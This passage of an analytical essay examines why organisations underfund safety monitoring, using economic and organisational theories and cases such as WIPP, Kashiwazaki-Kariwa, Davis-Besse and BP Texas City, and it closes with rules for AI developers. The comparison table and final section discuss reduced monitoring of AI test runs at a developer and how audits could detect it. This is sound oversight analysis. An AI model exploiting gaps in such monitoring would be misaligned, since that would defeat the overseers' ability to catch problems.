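Both are worth £0.8 million a year to society. But if each costs £0.2 million, an owner with £300 million will buy the preventive device and not the monitor. In Shavell's model, precautions make an accident less likely but don't reduce the damage, as in the last column. His argument therefore applies more strongly to equipment that only limits damage, such as the air monitors at WIPP.

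Such an owner would not want full insurance either. If the firm with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear.

The incentive to buy a monitor also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability an owner pays for any harm it causes, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. If a court applying the negligence rule would accept the monitor as sufficient care, buying it frees the owner from liability. In the example, buying it is then financially worthwhile for any owner with more than £200 million, instead of £400 million. Shavell also found that negligence gives owners a stronger incentive to take care. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability gives the stronger incentive when precautions cost money rather than effort.

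The manager who decides whether to buy the monitor may weigh the choice differently from the owner. A manager who stays for three years has a 99.7 percent chance (0.999³) of never seeing the accident. Going without the monitor saves £0.6 million in that time, and the saving appears in every annual budget. The manager has this incentive regardless of how much the owner could pay.

Limited liability seems to matter for small companies, as the Texas drillers showed when they had to buy insurance, but it explains the nuclear cases much less well. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Fukushima Daini had the same owner with the same assets, but the owner let the intruder detectors decline at only one of them. A reactor owner also has a good reason to prevent an accident even if the law limits what it must pay to others, because it could lose the reactor. That potential loss is a weaker reason to buy a monitor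 that protects only workers and neighbours.

### Paying for what managers can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. In one of their examples, a production worker also has to look after a machine. If pay rises with each item produced, the worker may produce more and take less care of the machine.

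The mathematics is short in the simplest case. Let t₁ be the effort the worker puts into output and t₂ the effort put into upkeep. The employer pays a₁ for each unit of effort on output and a₂ for each unit on upkeep. The cost of effort to the worker, C, depends only on the total, so an hour is equally tiring in either task. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise:

**a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)**

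An extra hour of work is equally burdensome in either task, so the worker spends it on whichever pays more. The worker will do both only if the rates of pay for output (a₁) and upkeep (a₂) are equal. When nobody can measure upkeep, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for output draws all the effort away from upkeep. The best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus. This relies on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do a certain amount of work without a bonus and do not mind how they divide it. If the two tasks compete less directly for the worker's time, a bonus draws away only part of the effort.

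The theory predicts the worst neglect where rewards for output are strong and nobody measures the condition of the instruments. WIPP fits this well. According to one critic, the contract rewarded waste disposal but not the condition of equipment, and staff put off tests that might have stopped the work. It is not known whether these staff gained personally.

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant fits this explanation less well. None of its reactors was producing electricity in 2020, and the security group had no output target to distract it. Managers there could instead measure savings, and they treated the budget guidelines as targets.

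Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered who should own the equipment, since an owner benefits from looking after it. While the contractor JNSS owned the detectors and repaired them for a fixed payment, each failure meant more work for no extra pay. Once the plant began to pay for each repair, JNSS had less to gain from preventing failures. This change may have made the problem worse, but cannot have started it, because long repairs had begun about two years earlier.

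The model is based on the assumption that upkeep is hard to measure. This is only partly true of safety monitoring equipment, because anyone can count missed functional tests. The model explains what staff do when nobody checks the test dates, but not why managers fail to check them.

### Feedback from production and from protection

One explanation is that managers hear about production all the time and hardly ever about protection. The British psychologist James Reason made this argument in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Managers see figures for output and costs every day. When protection works, they see only an absence of accidents, which does not show how close they came to one. Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* adopts Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". People have to keep working to make sure that nothing happens, and then they take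 the result for granted.

If this is right, we would expect staff to repair a fault faster when it disrupts work. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, staff prioritised repairs to entry gates over intruder detectors because a faulty gate made people queue. The contractor at WIPP gave repairs due priority only when a fault immediately affected waste handling.

However, people in both places knew about the faults, just as staff at Davis-Besse knew that the filters kept clogging. They lacked a sign that the faults were dangerous. Reason's argument therefore explains why known faults got low priority, as well as why hidden ones went undetected. It also suggests that more fault reports would not have helped much unless they included the possible consequences.

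### Output first, breakdowns later

Cutting maintenance can also look like a success at first. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. In its model, output is the time people spend working multiplied by capability, which is how much each hour of work yields. Capability declines slowly without upkeep, so supervisors who postpone maintenance get a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs. Later, as output falls, they take even more time from maintenance to make up for it, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

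A small run with invented numbers shows the pattern. A crew has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them on upkeep, just enough to hold capability at its maximum of 1. The other 80 hours produce 80 units. Capability changes from year to year as follows:

**next year's capability = 0.9 × this year's capability + 0.005 × weekly hours of upkeep**

Managers then cut upkeep to 10 hours a week, which leaves 90 for production.

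| Weekly output in | Upkeep stays at 20 hours | Upkeep cut to 10 hours | Cut to 10 hours, then restored from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Year 2 | 80 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Year 3 | 80 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Year 4 | 80 | 77.8 | 69.2 |
| Year 5 | 80 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Year 6 | 80 | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| Year 7 | 80 | 68.9 | 72.1 |

A manager who cuts upkeep and leaves after three years gets higher output in each of those years than before the cut. The successor takes over as output declines, and restoring upkeep would reduce it further at first. The benefit of restoring it appears only in year 7, so a successor who also stays three years gets more output by leaving the cut in place.

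Managers can also misread the early gains. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers press for six more hours of productive work per person each week. Workers gain two of those hours by giving up breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see only the extra output and conclude that people had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true amount. They apply more pressure the next time output falls.

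The article's evidence suggests that a low budget is not always the problem. In 1991 the chemical company DuPont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. Much of the money went on overtime and rushed orders for parts. After DuPont started a training programme, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted it, while they rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that took part may have had keener managers, which could explain some of the difference.

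BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same training in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. Its online analysers, which measure the product as it flows, later went from working 75 percent of the time to 97 percent, and staff began to trust their readings. The figures come from people involved in the programme, who had reason to present it well. Workers at the same refinery had known for eight years how to avoid burning off butane as waste. The fix eventually took two weeks and $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year. The refinery could have afforded it earlier. The spare air monitor that stood idle at WIPP is a similar case, although moving it would not have earned the contractor anything.

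That difference limits how well the capability trap explains under-investment in monitoring. Better analysers brought in money for the Lima refinery by letting it adjust its product more precisely, but a better gas detector does not bring in money. If a plant neglects a pump, output eventually falls and managers have a reason to reconsider, whereas neglecting a detector saves money every year until there is an accident.

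The trap can still affect monitors indirectly, when the technicians who should be testing them are busy with breakdowns elsewhere. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's few repair engineers were overloaded, but the plant restored its detectors within weeks once the regulator insisted, much faster than an organisation deep in the trap should be able to recover.

### Drift towards a limit nobody can see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how many separate decisions can add up to neglect. He pictured daily work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly vary how they do their jobs. Because managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort, these variations tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign can push back, but only for as long as it continues.

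The boundary of safe operation is hard to see because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. Weakening one layer has no visible effect, and the danger depends on what other people have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions on ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and harbours. People in different departments had each tried to work economically, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

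Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, argued that competition forces managers to keep adapting, and that they therefore need visible indicators of the limits of safe operation. Monitoring equipment is one of the few things that can show these limits. If managers save money on it, they also lose the means of noticing how far they have drifted.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fits this pattern most closely. Renewing the lease, switching from leasing to buying, and cutting inspections and repair staff each had a separate justification, and nobody assessed these decisions together. The habit of waiting until several detectors had failed and then placing a single order also reflects the tendency to minimise effort.

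WIPP fits Rasmussen's theory of drift only partly. The contractor's order to run the mine without any monitor was a single large step, and a faulty accident analysis had led to the monitors' low safety classification. The theory also does not predict which plants will drift. Fukushima Daini belonged to the same company and considered the same saving, but its managers rejected it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that the forces Rasmussen described are enough to cause drift, but not how strong they are at any real plant.

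### Getting used to a fault

Organisations can drift away from safety rules even when their staff know them. Diane Vaughan explained how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Years earlier, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that budget and schedule pressure contributed by shaping what people at NASA regarded as ordinary engineering practice, and she rejected the view that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule.

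If Vaughan's account applies, the records should show people openly reporting a fault, reviewing it and accepting it. Secrecy would count against it. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa again fits well, since the security group reported its faults openly and took the regulator's silence for approval. At WIPP, operators routinely disabled malfunctioning monitors, but staff also postponed tests because they expected the monitor to fail. They were avoiding proof of a defect they did not consider acceptable, which fits an explanation based on incentives better.

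Years without an accident are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose a security manager thinks the yearly chance of a serious intrusion is equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of five years without an intrusion is 77 percent at the higher risk and 99.5 percent at the lower. After five such years, the manager should still give the higher risk a probability of 77/(77 + 99.5), or about 44 percent, only slightly less than the original 50 percent.

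### How the cases differ

| Case | What the organisation neglected | Who saved | Who knew | What stood in for the monitoring | Evidence that cost was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPP air monitors | Repairs and monthly tests | The contractor, by avoiding interruptions | Technicians and managers | Roof inspections, meant to prevent a large release | Good for pressure to dispose of waste, weak for a lack of money |
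| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa intruder detectors | Replacement and prompt repair | TEPCO, through lower lease fees | The security group, the contractor and auditors | Cameras and guards | Strong for the decision to save, moderate for its effect |
| Davis-Besse reactor head | Inspection of the head, and the cause of rust in the filters | FirstEnergy, by postponing work and a shutdown | Staff saw acid and rust but misread them | Searches for other leaks, and signs expected first at older plants | Strong for the date of the shutdown, weak for the missing openings |
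| Old analogue instruments at American reactors | Replacement | Owners, by postponing a large expense | Owners and the regulator | Recalibration and refurbished parts | Strong, together with slow approval |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Length and depth of testing | OpenAI, mainly in time | Testers and managers | Automated tests | Moderate, from anonymous testimony |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Monitoring of some test runs | Unknown | One team saw early signs, but leaders did not know what they meant | An isolated test environment | Weak |

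These organisations put off spending for different reasons. TEPCO cut a regular expense, while reactor owners with analogue instruments avoided a large investment. The contractor at WIPP and FirstEnergy at Davis-Besse were mainly trying to stay on schedule. A larger maintenance budget would probably have helped most at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and might have changed little at Davis-Besse.

The cases also differ in what people knew. Staff at WIPP and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa knew that particular instruments did not work. The radiation monitors at Davis-Besse did work, but staff attributed the rust clogging them to the wrong leak. Theories about incentives are more useful for explaining why people leave a known fault alone than why they misdiagnose one.

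In nearly every case, people could point to something else that seemed to provide protection. The economic models leave this out because the owners and workers in them choose only how much care to take. In practice, managers seldom have to argue for less safety because they can argue that a cheaper arrangement is just as good. If the substitute is weak, this can go unnoticed until someone tests it.

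### Hindsight and other objections

All these explanations rely heavily on investigations done after something had gone wrong, which exposes them to hindsight bias. Once people know how events turned out, they tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. An old complaint about an air monitor looks like a clear warning to someone who knows that a drum later broke open, but at the time it was one of many problem reports.

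If managers leave one problem report in five unanswered, and an accident involves three pieces of equipment that staff had reported, the chance that at least one report was still unanswered is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Investigators would therefore find an ignored warning in about half of such accidents, even if ignoring warnings had no effect on accidents. Broken rules are even easier to find. Rasmussen noted that people practically never follow written instructions to the letter, even in nuclear plants, so someone will usually have broken one before an accident.

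Written objections from before the event are the best protection against hindsight bias. JNSS warned TEPCO about smaller repair crews before the regulator took any interest, and an engineer at Davis-Besse questioned the plant's inspection commitment in 1994. Such documents prove that someone saw the problem, but not that it stood out from everything else managers had to deal with. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa case is also less exposed to hindsight bias because there was no known break-in to influence the investigators' judgement.

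Some of the theories are flexible enough to explain almost anything. A lack of money can explain why a poor company neglects its monitors, and the expense of lost production can explain why a rich one does. If a plant has had no accident, the explanation can be that it has not yet drifted far enough. *The Capability Trap* applies Repenning and Sterman's idea to child abuse, a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and the American health care system. An idea this broad may describe something real but be little help in predicting which plant will neglect its gas detectors.

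The theories are more useful if evidence could contradict them. The capability trap can explain neglect only where the neglect first raised output or saved money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument would be weaker if neglect were just as common where nobody's pay or reputation depended on output or savings. If Shavell's theory is right, firms with few assets should neglect monitoring more than otherwise similar firms with more assets.

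Incompetence is a serious alternative to all the cost-based explanations, and the errors in three cases did not require a financial motive. At WIPP, unqualified reviewers approved a safety document that left out an important accident. TEPCO's independent committee blamed poor understanding more than efforts to save money, and staff at Davis-Besse misjudged how soon their nozzles could crack.

The direction of the mistakes can help distinguish incompetence from cost pressure. Incompetence alone should sometimes lead to needless tests and too many monitors. In these cases the mistakes mostly reduced work or avoided expense, which suggests that people accept a convenient error more readily than an inconvenient one. This pattern is only suggestive, because investigators were looking for neglect and would have had little reason to record needless tests. The two causes can also combine, since an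 organisation that economises on specialists will make more mistakes. Rasmussen objected to explanations that stop at human error because, if cost pressure has already weakened several layers of protection, preventing one person's mistake leaves the plant open to the next.

Finally, some delay is rational. If the accident in the earlier example had a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, the monitor would be worth £0.16 million a year, less than its cost. Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, so sensible people may disagree about whether to buy the monitor.

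An organisation may have good reason to delay installing a monitor that is clearly worth having. At the original odds, each month of delay costs £50,000 on average, after subtracting the running costs saved. If installing the monitor now required an extra shutdown costing £1 million, it would make sense to wait up to 20 months for a planned one. Owners of old reactors can make a similar case for waiting while their existing instruments still work.

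That defence holds only if someone has estimated the risk and decided how long the delay could last. Nobody at Davis-Besse estimated the risk before postponing the inspection openings, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had no limit on how long cameras could substitute for a failed detector.

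## Rules and incentives meant to protect monitoring

American reactor licences contain the kind of time limit that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa lacked. Each licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs, how often technicians must test it, and what the owner must do when it fails. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires an owner whose equipment falls below the required level to shut the reactor down or take another action that the licence permits. The list must include the control-room instruments that detect serious deterioration of the pipes and vessel holding the cooling water.

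### Repair deadlines

When a listed component is clearly broken, the specifications define how long the reactor may keep running and which compensatory measures the owner must take, according to *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. This deadline limits the repair time R in the unavailability formula. For the example instrument with 0.5 hidden failures a year, thirty-day repairs add about 4 percentage points to its unavailability. If the plant must stop after three days, slow repairs can add at most 0.4 percentage points while it is running.

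*Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants* (Mankamo, 1993), written for the International Atomic Energy Agency, pointed out that some deadlines are too short for the repairs they cover. Engineers originally set these deadlines largely by judgement, without calculating the risk. If the broken equipment helps to cool the reactor after a shutdown, running for another day during the repair may be less dangerous than shutting down without it.

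A repair deadline starts only when someone knows about the fault, so owners have a reason not to look for one. Suppose a plant tests the example instrument every month while the reactor is running. Each test has about a 4 percent chance of finding a fault. If one fault in ten takes too long to repair and forces a two-day shutdown, the average test costs about $7,000 in lost sales at Comanche Peak's winter prices. Postponing the test until the next planned shutdown avoids that cost. Staff at WIPP put off tests for a similar reason.

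Reactor licences require owners to test their monitoring instruments. An owner that skips a test breaches the licence on a known date, even if the instrument works. WIPP's formal safety requirements contained no tests for its monitors, so nobody outside the site had a test date to check. The licence requirement still depends on inspectors checking the dates, and in 2026 the NRC was considering cutting inspection hours by 40 percent.

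Staff can also run a test on schedule but make it easier to pass. The NRC's *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining Operability* (1998) told inspectors to look for maintenance or adjustments that could hide the equipment's real condition when done just before a test. At one plant, the procedure for calibrating hydrogen analysers had technicians check and adjust a gas flow before recording how accurate the analysers were. At another, one switch opened two valves together, and technicians always timed valve A first. This moved valve B just before its own test, which could free it if it had been sticking. The NRC cited both plants for violations.

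The guidance accepts such preparation before a test if it protects people or equipment and someone has evaluated it in advance. It also warns that pressure to finish an outage leads plants to combine maintenance with testing. A technician who took readings from a dusty detector before and after cleaning it would learn whether it had been working and whether it works now.

Owners have a fair complaint that the specifications can demand too many tests. An instrument gives no protection while it is out of service for testing. If each test takes it out for a time τ, its unavailability (leaving out repairs) is:

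**U ≈ λT/2 + τ/T, which is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ)**

If each test takes four hours, the example instrument's unavailability is lowest when it is tested about every 16 days. For an instrument that suffers a hidden failure only once in 100 years, the best interval is about 110 days, and testing monthly instead would roughly double its unavailability. NRC's *Allowable ECCS Equipment Outage Periods* attributes 30 to 80 percent of the unavailability of emergency cooling systems to permitted outages.

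In *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), the NRC agreed that dropping some of the tests required of running reactors would improve safety and reduce wear. But it found that most of the testing was important and that only a small fraction of the intervals should be longer. American reactor owners can now take control of most test intervals, using industry guidance. They have a sound reason to lengthen some intervals and a financial reason to lengthen others, and an outsider needs the failure data to tell which is which.

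A limit also does not prevent mistakes. In January 2015, operators at the Wolf Creek reactor closed valves for maintenance, intending to disable one of two emergency cooling systems for the few hours that the specifications allowed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance*, they disabled both while the reactor was at full power.

### Counting overdue tests

Technical specifications apply to individual instruments. To see whether a whole site is neglecting its monitors, managers need figures such as the number of overdue tests. Few oil and chemical companies had such figures before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005.

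A tower there overflowed with flammable liquid while its instruments misled the operators. One high-level alarm sounded, but another failed. The level gauge showed less than nine feet and falling while the liquid was rising towards 158 feet, because the gauge had been calibrated using data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975. These details come from *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007), in which the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a small federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, summarises its investigation. The board also found that BP's executives had relied too heavily on injury statistics when judging how safe their sites were.

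After the CSB asked the industry for better indicators, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, issued Recommended Practice 754 in 2010, which sorts indicators into four tiers. Companies can report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each plant, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of dangerous material, so an outsider who sees only those figures learns about a broken gas detector after a leak, if at all. Counts of overdue tests belong in the internal tiers. BP's board now follows overdue inspections and tests along with fires and leaks.

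HSG254, the British regulator's guide to such indicators, pairs two measures for each safeguard. For alarms, these are the percentage of functional tests done on schedule and the number of alarms that fail in a test or in use. Either figure is easy to misread without the other. The table is for a hypothetical plant with 100 detectors like the example instrument, about four of which will have failed by the time of a monthly test.

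| What staff do | Tests reported on time | Faults recorded | Detectors still broken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every detector as they find it, and repair the faulty ones | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| Clean every detector first, which cures the four | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Put off the five detectors they suspect, including the four | 95% | 0 | 4 |
| Sign the sheets without testing | 100% | 0 | 4 |

The plant where staff report faults honestly has the worst fault record. A manager who knows the usual failure rate should be suspicious of a plant that tests 100 old detectors and finds nothing wrong. The last row is close to what happened at Texas City, where the CSB found that supervisors knew about problems with the level gauge but signed off equipment checks that had not been done. The refinery's maintenance software also let people close work orders for repairs nobody had made. A count of overdue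 work would not have included these checks or repairs.

Direct measurements are harder to manipulate. CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* includes advice to Patterson, a drilling company, to track how often crews switch off a rig's alarm horns or its whole alarm system, and how often the alarms have the correct settings. A control system can log this automatically. Tracking the hours that equipment was out of service would similarly have exposed the long repairs at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, though it would not have exposed an undiscovered fault in a detector.

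### Bonuses

Managers may ignore reliable figures if their pay depends on something else. Maslen and Hopkins (2014) report in *Paying Bonuses for Safety* that analyses of Texas City showed BP's senior executives had incentives that worked against preventing fires and explosions. A 2004 survey quoted by the CSB found that people at the refinery believed "production and budget compliance gets ... rewarded before anything else".

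In *Do incentives work?*, sociologists Sarah Maslen and Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University used interviews, observation and company documents to study incentives at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They found discomfort with the idea that money might affect safety decisions, but argue that incentives still shape managers' priorities because a bonus also brings approval and recognition. They conclude that a company that pays bonuses for financial performance must also pay them for preventing major accidents.

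This study was qualitative, so it is good evidence of how managers think about bonuses but cannot show that plants with such bonuses test their detectors more often. *Risky Rewards*, the researchers' book from the same work, also considers how such payments can backfire. If a manager loses money for every recorded accident or broken instrument, the easiest way to protect the bonus is to record fewer of them. WIPP's contractors faced a similar incentive when the Department of Energy counted self-reported problems against them.

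SHP (2022) described a study at an energy company in which the researchers were more sceptical about rewarding results. They found that cash bonuses tied to safety outcomes had little influence on behaviour and could make people less open about risks and divert their effort. They advised ending these bonuses in the long term, and the company removed its injury rate from the bonus calculation. They saw some value in rewarding useful work, such as safety activities at the sites. Rewarding such work is compatible with Maslen and Hopkins's conclusion if the bonus depends on timely tests and repairs and is not reduced for faults that the tests reveal.

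A bonus may also be too small or too obscure to notice. *Do rewards affect a company's safety performance?* (van de Ven, 2015) described a company with high-risk activities where safety formally counted towards variable pay, but interviewees did not experience it that way. If output decides 60 percent of a manager's potential £50,000 bonus and instrument tests decide 5 percent, hitting the output target is worth £30,000 and testing every instrument on time is worth £2,500.

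Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests reducing the reward for output instead, which does not require anyone to measure upkeep. Some indirect support comes from a study of 2,000 firms between 2000 and 2018, reported by HR Grapevine (2025). Workplace violations were 6.7 percent higher where the chief executive's wealth gained more from swings in the share price. Stock options reward such swings because they pay out if the price rises but cost the holder nothing more if it collapses. However, bold firms may both grant more options and break more rules, and the violations were not specifically about monitoring.

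### A safety review before a budget cut

Chemical plants in the United States must already carry out a "management of change" review of how an alteration to a process or its equipment could affect safety before they make it. In 1999 BP ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at its refineries without such a review. Texas City then cut the number of control board operators in the tower's area from two to one, and in 2003 gave the remaining operator a third process unit to run. The CSB concluded that the accident would have been less likely if BP had assessed how these changes could affect safety.

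In March 2007 the board therefore urged the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, to extend the requirement to reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts. A 2002 survey had found that only 44 percent of chemical companies included organisational changes in their reviews. OSHA replied that its rule already covered such changes if they affected the process or equipment, and offered to explain this in a memorandum to its regional offices. The board (CSB) rejected the offer in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). A memorandum is easier to withdraw than a rule, and a company fined on the basis of one could argue that the rule itself had not given it fair warning.

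By March 2025, this was the only one of the board's 26 recommendations from Texas City still open. OSHA had been working on a wider revision of the rule, but in autumn 2024 it moved the project back from the proposed rule stage to an earlier one, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*. A September 2025 listing on GovInfo shows the project among the agency's long-term actions. It was still there in 2026, which means OSHA expected to take no new step within 12 months, as Orr & Reno's *OSHA regulatory agenda 2026* explains. Such delay is typical. The public health researcher Celeste Monforton (2016) counted 13 CSB recommendations that would have required OSHA to write or change a rule, and found that it had acted on one.

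In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed loosening its rules on chemical accidents and bringing them back into line with OSHA's, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (Duvall, Lanham and colleagues, 2026). OSHA's rule does not explicitly require a review of budget cuts, so the change would not fill that gap.

The evidence that a review would help comes mostly from investigators' judgement. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa offers a rough comparison, since it changed its detector contracts without the kind of check that led Fukushima Daini to keep its own. A review would probably reveal an underfunded monitor before the money has gone, when that knowledge is most useful. It also identifies who is responsible for the decision, which makes it harder for each department to assume that another has checked.

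But the safeguard works only when there is a decision to review. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and a maintenance budget stays the same for ten years, the budget loses about 26 percent of its value, slightly more than BP's cut, without anyone deciding to reduce it. A rule could require a review whenever staffing or inflation-adjusted spending has fallen by a set amount since the last one. Another weakness is that managers who want the saving may write the review themselves. Existing rules also did not protect Texas City. A CSB investigator said that the accident would probably not have happened if the refinery had fully followed the standard already in force, and one study that the standard required was 13 years overdue.

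The White House has proposed closing the CSB, arguing that it duplicates work by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. The board has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official quoted in the same article, said that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke a rule, while the board can look at causes that no rule covers. Cutting a maintenance budget is usually such a cause. In June 2026 a House committee voted to keep the board's funding at $14 million for 2027, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), but both houses of Congress and the president still had to agree.

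### Peers, insurers and bonds

The American nuclear industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, who are well placed to notice warning signs such as a filter that needs changing every other day. INPO keeps its plant assessments confidential, which encourages frank answers but prevents neighbours and investors from seeing a bad result. INPO's harsh assessment of Davis-Besse became public only through a leak, after workers had found the cavity.

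Reviewers from TEPCO's other sites noticed the slow repairs at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa but accepted a reassuring answer. A peer review therefore needs to have some consequence. In the United States, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is jointly owned by the plant owners, provides part of that consequence. It insures their plants against damage and considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums.

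Insurance can make a monitor worth buying, but only if the insurer checks it. In the earlier invented example, a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost £1 billion, or £200 million with a working monitor. A fair premium for full cover is £1 million a year without the monitor and £200,000 with it. The £800,000 discount more than pays for a monitor costing £200,000 a year. But if the insurer never inspects the monitor, the owner can claim the discount, stop maintaining it and save the £200,000 as well. An insurer that covers only the plant also has no reason to offer a discount for an air monitor that protects the people next door.

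American law caps a nuclear owner's liability for damage to others at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues note in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that this cap leaves a gap between the compensation and the possible harm. Above the cap, the owner has no financial reason to limit the damage further, like the firm in Shavell's model that cannot pay.

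Some regulators require a bond, which is money or a guarantee that a company provides before it starts work and recovers only if it meets its obligations. A bond gives the company a reason to prevent damage that it might otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt. Texas created a similar incentive by requiring drillers to carry insurance, and Boomhower found that this improved small producers' environmental records. Bonds suit obligations that are easy to check, such as sealing an old well. A regulator who holds a bond still does not know whether the gas detectors work, and few companies could provide a bond large enough to cover a reactor disaster.

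### Protection for people who report faults

Technicians and contractors usually know about a broken monitor before auditors do. American law bars nuclear plant owners and their contractors from punishing employees who raise safety concerns, and staff can take a concern directly to the NRC. These reports can reveal underfunding that no indicator shows, such as a refused request for parts.

Legal protection works best against dismissal, which leaves a record. It does much less against informal retaliation, such as the couple of weeks of unpleasant jobs that workers at WIPP expected after filing a problem report. People may also keep quiet without any threat. After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, company officials wrote that cost pressures had "inhibited the staff from asking the right questions".

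A contractor that speaks up risks losing its next contract, and a law that protects individual employees does not prevent that. JNSS spoke up anyway, but TEPCO sent the contractor back to the managers it was complaining about. A better channel would take complaints to someone who does not control the contractor's fees, and would require a written answer by a fixed date. The answer would also show later investigators who knew about the problem and why they left it unfixed.

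### Rules for AI developers

AI developers are now subject to early versions of several of these safeguards, but mostly without the tests and records that make them work in other industries. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes their claims hard to verify.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to addressing funding directly. It calls for adequate staff, funds and computing power for the people responsible for the most serious risks. These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The code sets no minimum share, so a developer can call almost any amount adequate. Even a fixed percentage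 would commit a developer to little unless it also said what the percentage was of, as OpenAI's promise of 20 percent shows. Regulators could use the code to detect underfunded monitoring if they asked for measurable results, such as the proportion of test runs monitored and the time staff take to investigate an alarm.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Outsiders could detect neglected monitoring only if the plan promised a specific level of it. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, which would leave them free to cut monitoring, much as WIPP's low safety classification left its contractor free to switch the monitors off. The law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may reveal more, because it covers the people who assess and manage those risks, and they would know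 if managers had refused them processors for monitoring.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor could find an underfunded monitor by comparing requests for staff and computing power with what managers granted, and by running a sample of old transcripts through a better monitor. An auditor who only checks that the developer has a monitoring policy would miss the underfunding. A year is also a long time between audits, because a new model can make monitoring software obsolete in months. The federal government, by contrast, plans to drop third-party audits from its chemical safety rules, according to *‘Profits Over Safety’*, an article in the progressive news outlet Common Dreams.

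The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It would expose a shortfall only if a company chose an inquisitive auditor and acted on the findings.

A voluntary promise can still acquire legal weight. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was found negligent for not having a working radio receiver to pick up warnings. Most tugs did not carry one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that went without an inexpensive monitor to save money. A lawsuit can reveal refused budget requests, but only after someone has suffered harm. Kierans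 and colleagues therefore want developers to document such trade-offs, and the reasons for them, as they make them. They argue that this would reduce a responsible developer's liability, though a developer with something to hide may be advised not to write anything down.

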